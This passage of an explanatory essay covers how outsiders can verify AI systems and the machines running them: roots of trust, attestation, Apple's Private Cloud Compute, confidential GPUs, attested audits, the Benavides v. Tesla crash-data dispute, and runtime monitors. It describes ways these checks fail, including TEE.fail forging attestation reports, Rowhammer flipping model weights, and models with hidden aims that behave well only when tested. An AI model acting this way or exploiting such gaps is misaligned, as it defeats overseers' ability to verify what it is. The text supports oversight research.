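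The signature check can also contain mistakes. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* describes flaws that made Supermicro controllers accept manipulated firmware as correctly signed. One resulted from an incomplete earlier fix. Supermicro knew of no attacks at the time. A verifier comparing the full hash with a published one would have detected the change, but moving the same faulty check to a separate chip would not have helped.

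Even a correct hash taken at start-up does not rule out a compromised controller. An attacker who exploits CVE-2024-54085 can take over a controller running AMI's genuine firmware, and if he changes only settings or data in memory, the firmware's hash will still match. However, the verifier can use the hash to identify the version as one with a known flaw, and refuse to rely on the controller until the operator updates the firmware.

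### Getting the measurements to a verifier

A measurement is of little use to a remote verifier if the suspect controller can forge it. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body behind Redfish, defines how one component can request another's identity and measurements. The verifier first obtains the component's certificate, a signed document that links its public key to its manufacturer, and then sends a fresh random number. The component signs its measurements together with this number, using a secret key that should never leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values.

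The random number prevents anyone from replaying an earlier healthy answer. Because the answer is signed, an untrusted controller can carry the messages. In many servers the management controller sends SPDM requests to the GPUs and network cards, and it can forward a verifier's random number and return the signed answer. A compromised controller can withhold the answer but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. It might also forward the request to a healthy component in another server, so the verifier has to know which individual component should answer, and the certificate has to identify that component. Confidential GPUs rely on similar signed reports.

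With a root of trust, the verifier no longer has to rely on the controller to report its own firmware accurately. She has to trust instead that the root of trust measured the firmware correctly, that its private key hasn't leaked, and that the manufacturer issued certificates only to genuine chips. She also needs reference hashes from someone other than the operator.

Shifting trust from the management controller to a separate root of trust is worthwhile because the root of trust can be much simpler. Management firmware often contains an entire operating system, a web server, remote-screen software and support for several network protocols. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in such firmware and built nine working exploits. A root of trust needs to do little more than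 hash, check signatures and protect keys, and it doesn't need its own web page or network port. It has less code that could contain mistakes, and outside experts can realistically review all of it, especially if the design is public. The first code it runs is usually fixed in the chip at manufacture, so an intruder can't rewrite it, but the manufacturer also can't fix a mistake in that code without replacing the chip.

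A public design doesn't prove that a particular chip was built to it, which matters if the verifier is a state that distrusts the manufacturer. The operator also has physical access to the server, and someone who can open the case may be able to replace a power sensor or feed it a false signal without changing any firmware measurement.

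## The Tesla Autopilot computer in Benavides v. Tesla

The management controller in a server normally can't read what a neural network computes, but some machines save part of their network's output, as a Tesla does when it crashes. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla told the court that it did not have this record, and experts working for the victims then recovered it from the car's own storage. The verifiers were first the police and later the plaintiffs. Tesla was in the operator's position because it wrote the car's software and received its data, even though a customer owned the car.

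### The crash and the missing snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

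After a crash like this, the car's computer packs video and other data into one file, the *collision snapshot*, and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's engineers can turn the snapshot into an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes this as the normal process. McGee's car sent its snapshot this way, and Tesla's servers acknowledged the file within minutes. The car then automatically "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports court testimony that this was standard practice for Teslas.

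About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, Corporal David Riso, took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. They were the media control unit, which runs the central screen, and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. A technician gave Riso data on a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data at the time.

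Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Tesla said it had searched for the identification numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no car log data beyond what it had already produced. The snapshot was on Tesla's servers the whole time, but the company had treated a missing index entry as proof that the file was missing.

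### Recovering the snapshot from a copy

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical adviser, a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly objected. He had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data, and he told Thadani and Siddiqui that switching the unit on and updating it would likely destroy evidence.

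His objection makes sense because of how computers delete files. A storage device keeps a file's contents separate from the entry that records their location. Unlinking removes the entry and marks the space as free, but the contents stay until the computer overwrites them. Almost as soon as a computer starts, it writes to its logs, creates temporary files and may install an update, any of which can overwrite the deleted file. Many flash storage devices also erase discarded data in the background whenever they have power. Alan Moore, the forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that starting the Autopilot unit launched automatic processes, possibly including software updates, in the same storage that held the snapshot. If the unit was running at the service centre in 2019, as Tesla's correction implies, the snapshot had already survived this risk once.

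A *forensic image* avoids the risk. To make one, the examiner copies every bit in storage, including space marked as free, without starting the device's normal software, and then does all further work on the copy. Ordinary copying would have missed the snapshot because it copies only files that still have an entry in the file system. Examiners usually also hash the image when they make it, so that either side can later check that nobody has changed it.

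The two sides inspected the units together on 30 October 2024. Tesla retrieved more log data from the media control unit but still produced no snapshot, while the plaintiffs' experts recovered all of the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit on his laptop and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and a confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Over the next few days he made the augmented video that Tesla had said it didn't have the data to make.

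The copy also contained the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its SHA-1 hash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts. The plaintiffs could use the location to tell Tesla where to look, and the hash to check that any file Tesla produced was the one the car had sent. The hash came from the car, so they did not have to rely on Tesla for it. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the file, with logs showing that it had been on the server since 9:16 p.m. Florida time on the day of the crash, two minutes after the crash at 9:14 p.m. Electrek's dates for this exchange don't fit the court's order well, but Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot since the start of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the sides exchange evidence.

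In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the automated-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman describes another potentially useful source of records in a crashed Tesla, a small memory card behind the dashboard. Its data can go back to the day of purchase, but the format is proprietary and hard to decode. Koopman advises lawyers to make sure that nobody touches the computer after a serious crash. Thadani and Siddiqui's account suggests that the plaintiffs' expert used the Autopilot unit's own storage, rather than this card as Koopman guessed.

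### What the record showed

In the video the jury saw, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also planned a path straight through Angulo's parked vehicle. At a steady 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second, the car would have reached the vehicle about 1.9 seconds after detecting it at that distance, and the pedestrian after about 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that separate log data would show the car's radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet away, or almost four seconds before reaching it.

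Electrek lists other findings from the recovered data. Autopilot was active, and the driver did not brake or override the steering. The car recorded no alert telling him to take over immediately. Its map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, yet the system stayed on. The plaintiffs could now establish these facts without relying on Tesla's description.

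Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the video showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

The video could not show why the network produced these outputs. The software logged the result "Pedestrian, 116 feet", but such a log does not include the activations that led to it. The network might have detected the pedestrian late because of the darkness, because the signs at the end of the road partly hid her, or because its training had included few similar scenes, and the log entry would look the same in each case. The planned path is also ambiguous, because the system might not have recognised that the road ended, or might have recognised this and still failed to change the path.

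Tesla (2025) offered a different kind of explanation in its post-trial motion. It said that the car's automatic braking was designed for objects in its lane, and that no car in the world in 2019 would have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. This may explain why the car did not brake after detecting the SUV, but it is a claim about the car's design, and checking it requires engineering documents and tests. An investigator who had the recorded video and exactly the same software could in principle rerun the network and read its activations.

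The logged outputs were much easier to interpret than activations would have been. Engineers had chosen categories such as "pedestrian" and units such as feet, so bridging the semantic gap mostly meant decoding an undocumented file format. greentheonly could do this because he had already worked on many other Tesla computers.

### Concealment or clumsy handling

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot. They claimed that Tesla had persuaded the police investigator, Riso, not to request it, that someone at the company had tried to delete it from the servers, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. Electrek reports that a Tesla lawyer told Riso what to write in his request for data, and that the resulting letter did not ask for the snapshot. The plaintiffs asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial or, failing that, to treat the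 car's defect as established.

Tesla replied that it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent one. Smith called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and said Tesla had no reason to hide evidence that helped its case. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The law firm Singleton, summarising a press report, says the manager, David Shoemaker, thought the deletion or move was probably accidental but didn't know how or why it had happened.

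In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intended to withhold or destroy the data. She did find a "negligent failure" to locate and produce it in time, and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and evaluating it. Electrek, which had trial testimony given after the judge's order, calls the episode a cover-up. The judge's finding deserves more weight because she had read depositions and arguments from both sides. The forensic copy proved that Tesla's statement was false, but it could not show whether anyone at Tesla knew that when the company made it.

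In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about that data, and that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

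Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. In September, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

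### Ports for reading a running chip

The plaintiffs' experts worked from flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. A network's activations are normally in working memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. To read the activations, an inspector has to connect to the computer while it runs. Many embedded computers, the kind built into cars and other equipment, have a connection that can help with this.

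The best-known connection is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, the industry group that developed it. It became a standard in 1990 and was originally designed to test whether chips were correctly soldered to a circuit board. A tester sends bits one after another through a chain of small cells at the chip's pins, then reads the bits that come out. Chip makers later used the same few wires to find faults in software. Through a JTAG port, an engineer can often stop a processor, read and change its registers and memory, and run the program one instruction at a time. Copilot, the card described earlier, could neither stop the processor nor read its registers.

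JTAG is slow, however. At 20 million bits per second, a plausible speed for such a port, copying 8 gigabytes of memory would take nearly an hour. The memory would keep changing during the copy unless the engineer stopped the processor, which would be dangerous in a moving car.

*On-chip trace* uses extra circuits to record the program's route as it runs, without stopping the processor. The circuits send the record to a buffer or out through dedicated pins. At a yes-or-no branch, they need to record little more than which way the program went. An analyst with a copy of the program can use these records to reconstruct the full sequence of instructions. The reconstruction fails if she has the wrong version, so trace also depends on a trustworthy reference.

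This method works well for ordinary software, but an inspector can learn little about a neural network from it. A network performs almost the same multiplications and additions whether the camera shows an empty road or a pedestrian. The numbers differ, but an instruction trace doesn't include them. Some trace circuits can also record data, but a large network produces far more numbers than they can usually carry. Networks also often run on a separate accelerator chip that the main processor's trace doesn't cover.

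### Locks that keep inspectors out

A port that can read and change everything in a computer is also useful to thieves. Someone with a cable might copy secret keys, extract the maker's software or switch off a safety check, so makers usually close these ports before they ship a product. The simplest way is to blow a fuse, a tiny element inside the chip that can change state only once. This permanently disables the port, so the maker can't use it either when a faulty unit comes back for repair.

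*Authenticated debug* keeps the port available to people the maker approves. The chip issues a random number, which the engineer sends to the holder of a secret key, normally the maker. The holder signs the number, and the chip opens the port if the signature is valid. As in SPDM, the random number prevents replays, and the maker can limit each approval to one chip. Confidential-computing systems for AI also restrict debugging, because an open debug port could expose the data they are meant to protect.

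In the Benavides case, a lock of this kind on the storage would have left the plaintiffs dependent on Tesla's cooperation. greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data and that he could not extract it after a similar accident today. He did not say which controls would stop him, but encrypting the storage would be enough, since even a perfect copy is unreadable without the key. Encryption has a legitimate use in keeping thieves from reading the video and journey records that a car's storage can contain, but it equally prevents a court-appointed examiner without the key from reading the data.

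A maker could give a second key to a regulator or another independent body. That body would have to protect it well, since a stolen key might open every car of that model. Access should also be read-only, because an examiner who can change the memory can't easily prove she didn't. Encrypted storage would need a similar arrangement for its decryption keys.

### Rules on access to crash data

Many cars already contain a recorder that outsiders can read, called an *event data recorder*. It saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed, brake and accelerator use, and whether the driver wore a seat belt. US regulations don't require every car to have one, but if a car does, its manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. With that tool, police and private experts can read the recorder without asking the manufacturer to interpret the car's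 internal files. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court's permission to retrieve it.

This recorder would have shown McGee's speed and his use of the pedals, but not what the cameras detected or the path Autopilot planned. A US rule issued in December 2024 lengthens the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten. This gives investigators more detail about how the car moved, but the required recording still doesn't include the network's outputs.

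An order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems. An amended version took effect in June 2025. Because the companies write the reports, the regulator gets information but not an independent reading of the system.

Some rules require an additional recorder in cars that can drive without constant supervision. China's mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles took effect in January 2026. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. It logs only events of this kind, so it can show that the system was driving but not whether it had detected a person ahead. Investigators must be able to read the recorder through a standard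 connection, even when the car's main power supply has failed. Autopilot requires a driver who supervises it at all times, so a car like McGee's would fall outside the UN requirement.

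## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, confidential GPUs and attestation

The plaintiffs in the Tesla case could examine the car's computer because the police had kept it. Customers of a hosted AI service can't examine the server, and they may not know which version of a model is answering them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, all without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use this episode to argue that many safety tests apply to a model's name and can't be traced to a particular system, because providers change the weights, instructions and filters while keeping the name.

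OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to some answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings of this code for six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to identify one configuration, not even the dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. Even a stable code would only be a statement by the operator. In *attestation*, a hardware component signs the statement given to the verifier, using a key that the operator is not supposed to have.

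### How attestation works

A computer starts in stages. Code fixed in the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a small program called the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel. In a *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes go into a register in protected hardware, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in many PCs and servers.

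Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only *extend* the register, which the hardware does by this rule:

new value = hash(old value joined with the new measurement)

The register starts at a fixed value, usually all zeros. If the machine loads firmware, then a bootloader, then a kernel, the register takes three values in turn:

R1 = hash(zeros joined with the firmware's hash)

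R2 = hash(R1 joined with the bootloader's hash)

R3 = hash(R2 joined with the kernel's hash)

If an intruder replaces the bootloader, the firmware hashes the altered version before running it, so R2 is already wrong when the intruder's code takes control. That code can keep extending the register, but to hide the change it would need a measurement that, joined with the wrong R2, hashes to the expected R3. Nobody can find one if the hash function is sound. Loading the same components in a different order also gives a different final value.

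The verifier can tell from the final value that something differs, but not what, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. She recomputes the register's value from the log, and if the result matches the signed value, she knows nobody has edited the log. Nothing measures the first stage, which is the code fixed in the chip, so this code is part of the root of trust.

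A measured boot of a whole cloud server covers a lot of software, much of it controlled by the operator's administrators. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that the host's operating system is not supposed to read or alter, so the measurement can cover less software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used versions, protect an entire virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. The processor hashes the virtual machine's starting contents and encrypts its memory with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to the virtual machine, but can access its data only in encrypted form.

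To check such a machine remotely, the verifier uses much the same exchange as in SPDM. She sends a fresh random number, and the protected hardware signs a report that contains this number and the measurements. She checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurements with reference values from a source she trusts. As with SPDM, the operator could get the report from a machine that passes these checks and then send the customer's requests to another one. To prevent this, the software inside the TEE usually creates an encryption key pair and includes the public key in the signed report. The customer then encrypts her requests to that key, so only a machine with the matching secret key can decrypt them.

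Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small test of the basic exchange in which one register held a value representing the model. The checking program accepted a fresh report from a good machine, flagged a changed model value, and rejected an old report sent in reply to a new random number. It also rejected a forged record of an AI agent's actions, because the signed report contained a hash of the real record. Sokolov used a software-emulated TPM and a made-up agent record, so the test shows that the protocol works but gives no evidence about the security of real hardware.

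### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The server needs the unencrypted request to answer it, so encryption alone can't keep the request from whoever runs the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system meant to prevent even Apple's staff from reading these requests.

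The servers use Apple's own chips and run a reduced operating system derived from iOS and macOS. A server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list of approved code so that nobody can add to it later. The same integrity protection covers the model files. The server deletes the data from a request after answering it, and generates new storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

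Apple publishes the measurements of all this software in a *transparency log*, a public list that it can add to but can't remove entries from without detection. Before sending a request, a user's device checks that the server's attested measurements match an entry in the log, and it encrypts the request only for servers that pass. Researchers can download the software images, check them against the log and run a version of the system on a Mac. Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the related updates came out earlier. A new version could therefore, in principle, serve users for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

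The user's device verifies the servers, but Apple writes the device's software, designs the server chips and issues the servers' certificates. A user who distrusts Apple therefore still depends on it. The public log does constrain Apple, because devices running unmodified software would refuse a secret server build that wasn't in the log. To use such a build, Apple would also have to change the software on people's phones, where researchers are more likely to find the change.

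In 2026 Apple extended the system to data centres it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most demanding requests, such as those where a model uses tools, now run on Google Cloud with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software and has promised to publish all of it. It also keeps a ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. Attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised. Apple said it would bring these protections to their full level gradually during a summer preview.

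### Confidential GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the main processor and its memory, but most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs, which have their own memory. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its H100 GPUs and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. According to an article in ACM Queue, the hypervisor of an ordinary server can read all of the GPU's memory, but in confidential mode the hardware blocks this access and leaves the hypervisor only a small set of controls for managing the GPU.

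The GPU has its own secret key and measures its own firmware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes an arrangement in which software in the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's signed report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The virtual machine can then send both its own report and the GPU's to a remote verifier to check. The verifier should insist on seeing the GPU's report, because a GPU that is running work may not have passed attestation. According to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper, the H100's generation, the driver blocks work until the attestation software marks the GPU as ready, but a user can also set that mark by hand.

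Confidential mode was at first hard to use for large models. A 140-gigabyte model, like the one in the earlier example, doesn't fit into the memory of a single H100, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* now lists two multi-GPU modes, and the NVIDIA release notes cover Blackwell B200 GPUs as well as Hopper ones. NVIDIA also reports very little loss of speed in its own test of serving Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell. In June 2026, Gloria Z still considered confidential computing less mature on GPUs than on ordinary processors, and noted that the largest models don't fit into a single TEE.

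Outsiders know less about the internals of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs than about Apple's software. NVIDIA has not published a full specification, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered sources. A verifier can confirm that an NVIDIA key signed an attestation report, but must trust NVIDIA for much of what the signature is supposed to guarantee.

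### Who offers attested inference in 2026

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, a smaller company that hosts models in TEEs, all run confidential inference services in production, according to Gloria Z. Microsoft's Azure has one too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes it as a language model inside a TDX virtual machine, with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, which is weaker evidence than a running service.

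These companies mostly use attestation to convince customers that nobody at the company can read their data. A regulator may care more about which model is running, and an attestation report can show this only if its measurements cover the model. Ansari classifies fifteen of the twenty mechanisms mentioned earlier as having a commercial basis in production, which means that the underlying technology is available but not that it would withstand a dishonest operator.

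### Keeping inspectors out along with everyone else

These designs protect users by removing the tools that an inspector would want. Apple's servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and type commands, and they have no interactive debugger or general logging system. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

NVIDIA makes a similar choice with *performance counters*, circuits that count events inside the GPU. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow, and a verifier might use them to check roughly what sort of work a GPU is doing. But the counts can depend on the data, so a spy could use them too. NVIDIA therefore disables all of them in full confidential mode. A separate mode, CC-DevTools, allows performance debugging, but a GPU started in this mode is clearly marked and fails attestation.

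Older methods of outside inspection also fail on confidential virtual machines. A card like Copilot, reading the machine's memory from outside, would get at best encrypted data, and hashing that data would reveal nothing about the program. A detector in the hypervisor, like Livewire, would have the same problem. The verifier therefore gets strong evidence of what the machine loaded, but the machine is designed to prevent anyone from observing what it does afterward.

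One way around this is to include the monitor in the software that the machine measures. Gloria Z suggests making every request pass through access controls, safety filters and logging inside the TEE, so that no person needs to read the user's messages. A probe on the model's activations could run there too. If an operator runs the probe on an ordinary server, the verifier can't tell whether it ran on the right model. Inside the TEE, the measurements could cover both the probe and the model, and the TEE could sign the scores.

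The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what to look for. If a probe score looks odd, the verifier can't log in and investigate. The operator has to build new software, publish it and restart the machine with different measurements, and by then the odd state is gone. Apple plans to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which should help them study the software on real hardware but presumably won't let them watch the model handle actual users' requests.

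### Tying a test result to a model

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone tested it, but customers still have to trust whoever reports the test and whoever computes the hash. *Attestable Audits* moves both jobs into TEEs. The scheme is for cases where the model's developer won't hand over the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train the model to pass.

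A trusted execution environment (TEE) starts from a public software image and issues a signed report containing a new encryption key. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then uses the key to encrypt the model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test. Software inside the TEE hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and produces a single overall score. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

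A second TEE later serves customers. It hashes the model it receives, compares the hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement that links the model, her prompt, the answer and the audit score. If she finds the model doing something the audit should have caught, she can take this statement to a regulator as evidence.

The scheme can also handle a model that has been compressed to save memory. Compression changes a model's hash to an unrelated one, so the TEE compresses the model itself and signs a statement linking the two hashes. This proves where the compressed model came from but not that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference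 to both compression and context size (how much text the model could take in). The two models scored about the same on a test of toxic replies.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors, in the TEEs that Amazon's cloud offers, with 500 prompts per test. It was slow and expensive:

| | In the TEE, on processors | Without a TEE, on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
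| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in the table give about 48 times. The lower figure is consistent with comparing the GPU to processors without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, though they had not built that version.

Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon, which runs the cloud as well. The parties could repeat an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake, but it puts the weights and test questions at greater risk, because an attacker can read them by breaking any one of the TEEs.

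Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove that an audited model was driving. In a case like Benavides, the record would have settled which software was in the car. The experts would still have needed the crash data to find out what the car detected, and neither the record nor the crash data would have shown why it detected what it did.

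### What a valid report leaves open

An attestation report can be valid without covering the model. Weights are often too large to include in the image that a TEE measures when it starts, so the software loads them afterwards. Unless that software hashes the weights and adds the hash to the report, the verifier learns which program is running but not which model. Sokolov points out that not all deployments take this step.

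Even if an attestation report covers the model, it doesn't show whether the model is any good. Bicakci proposes attestation for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency could prove to a rejected applicant that the declared model read the unaltered application under the declared scoring rules, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. The score could still be unfair or scientifically wrong. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, makes a similar point about code. A hash is meaningful only when it leads to something like an audit, and a public log doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the software listed in it.

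Hidden behaviour is a harder problem because it can be in the model before anyone computes a hash, like the hidden aim in the first section. If the model acts differently only in a rare situation, an attested audit helps only if the test includes that situation. A model that detects a test may also behave well only during the test.

The model can also change after the machine has measured it. *Rowhammer* is a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that this can happen on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, and that the flipped bits can make a model less accurate. A hash taken when the model was loaded will not show these changes.

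How much damage a single flipped bit does depends on its position. In the first section's example, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changed it by less than one per cent. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale, turns the same weight into about 1.7 × 10^38, which can swamp everything else the layer computes. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which flipping 13 bits out of 93 million reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

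NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. *GPUThor* (2026) disputes that this is enough and reports causing far more errors than earlier work had, including on GPUs with the protection switched on. Although the A6000 is not one of the confidential GPUs, and none of this work shows that anyone has altered a model in an attested service, it does show that a correct hash at loading is weak evidence about the weights hours or days later. The TEE could reduce the problem by hashing the weights again at random times, as Copilot's designers proposed for kernel code.

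### Checking the machine while it runs

*BARE-AI* proposes a different check, based on the model's activations. Small circuits added to an AI chip would compute a few statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero, how spread out the values are, and how far they have drifted from a stored profile of the undamaged model. A small classifier on the chip would then use these statistics to detect tampering with the weights. It reached up to 98% accuracy on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models. The system could also reset suspicious weights, which restored image models almost completely but language models only in part.

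Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the circuits would use under 4% more chip area and slow the model by about 10%, or 6% in a lighter setting. These figures come from a circuit design, not a finished chip. At this accuracy, a monitor that checked every few seconds might also raise many false alarms. The statistics come from activations that depend on users' data, so the designers of a confidential GPU would have to make sure that the statistics don't leak that data. NVIDIA switched off its performance counters because of the same concern.

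This kind of monitor can detect damaged weights without anyone knowing what the activations mean, because it compares the activations with a profile of the healthy model. A hidden aim that was already there when the profile was made would be part of what the monitor treats as normal, so the monitor can't detect it.

An attacker may also leave the weights alone and send input that exploits a bug in the program that runs the model. Huang, Kao and colleagues argue in *EXIA*, presented in February 2026, that attestation at launch is therefore inadequate, and propose also attesting everything that enters the protected program. A more privileged part of the TEE adds each input to a running hash, which depends on the order of the inputs as well as their content. The verifier computes a hash in the same way from the inputs she knows about. If the two hashes differ, the program has received something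 it shouldn't have.

The method added only 0.47% overhead when Huang and colleagues trained a language model of 124 million parameters, though one very small image model ran up to 18.3% slower in use. The main limitation is that the verifier has to know every input, which is possible for training on a public dataset or for a service with a single user. In a chat service with millions of users, nobody outside the company could compute the expected hash without seeing users' messages, which users wouldn't want to share. The method would also miss Rowhammer errors, since a flipped bit isn't an input.

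Small devices can go further and prove that they ran a particular computation. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cheap microcontrollers that signs a proof covering the sensor reading, the inference code, the model and the result. The device issues no proof if the processor doesn't complete the program as intended. On the test board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time, which implies that a whole run took more than a second. A car's vision system or a large language model is vastly bigger, and such a proof still wouldn't explain the result.

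### When the operator holds the machine

All of these checks assume that the signing keys stay inside the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that breaks this assumption. Someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 could obtain the keys that sign its attestation reports, then produce false reports that pass verification. SecurityWeek explains that the same keys could undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, letting an AI workload run without TEE protection while its reports look correct.

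Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's existing position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says TEEs promise protection even from attackers with full control of a machine's software. That is different from physical control of the machine.

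The companies' position is reasonable for many customers. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers and dishonest administrators, and the data centre's guards and locks keep most other people away from the hardware. But when the operator is the party being checked, the guards work for that party, and it can open its own servers in private and take as long as it likes.

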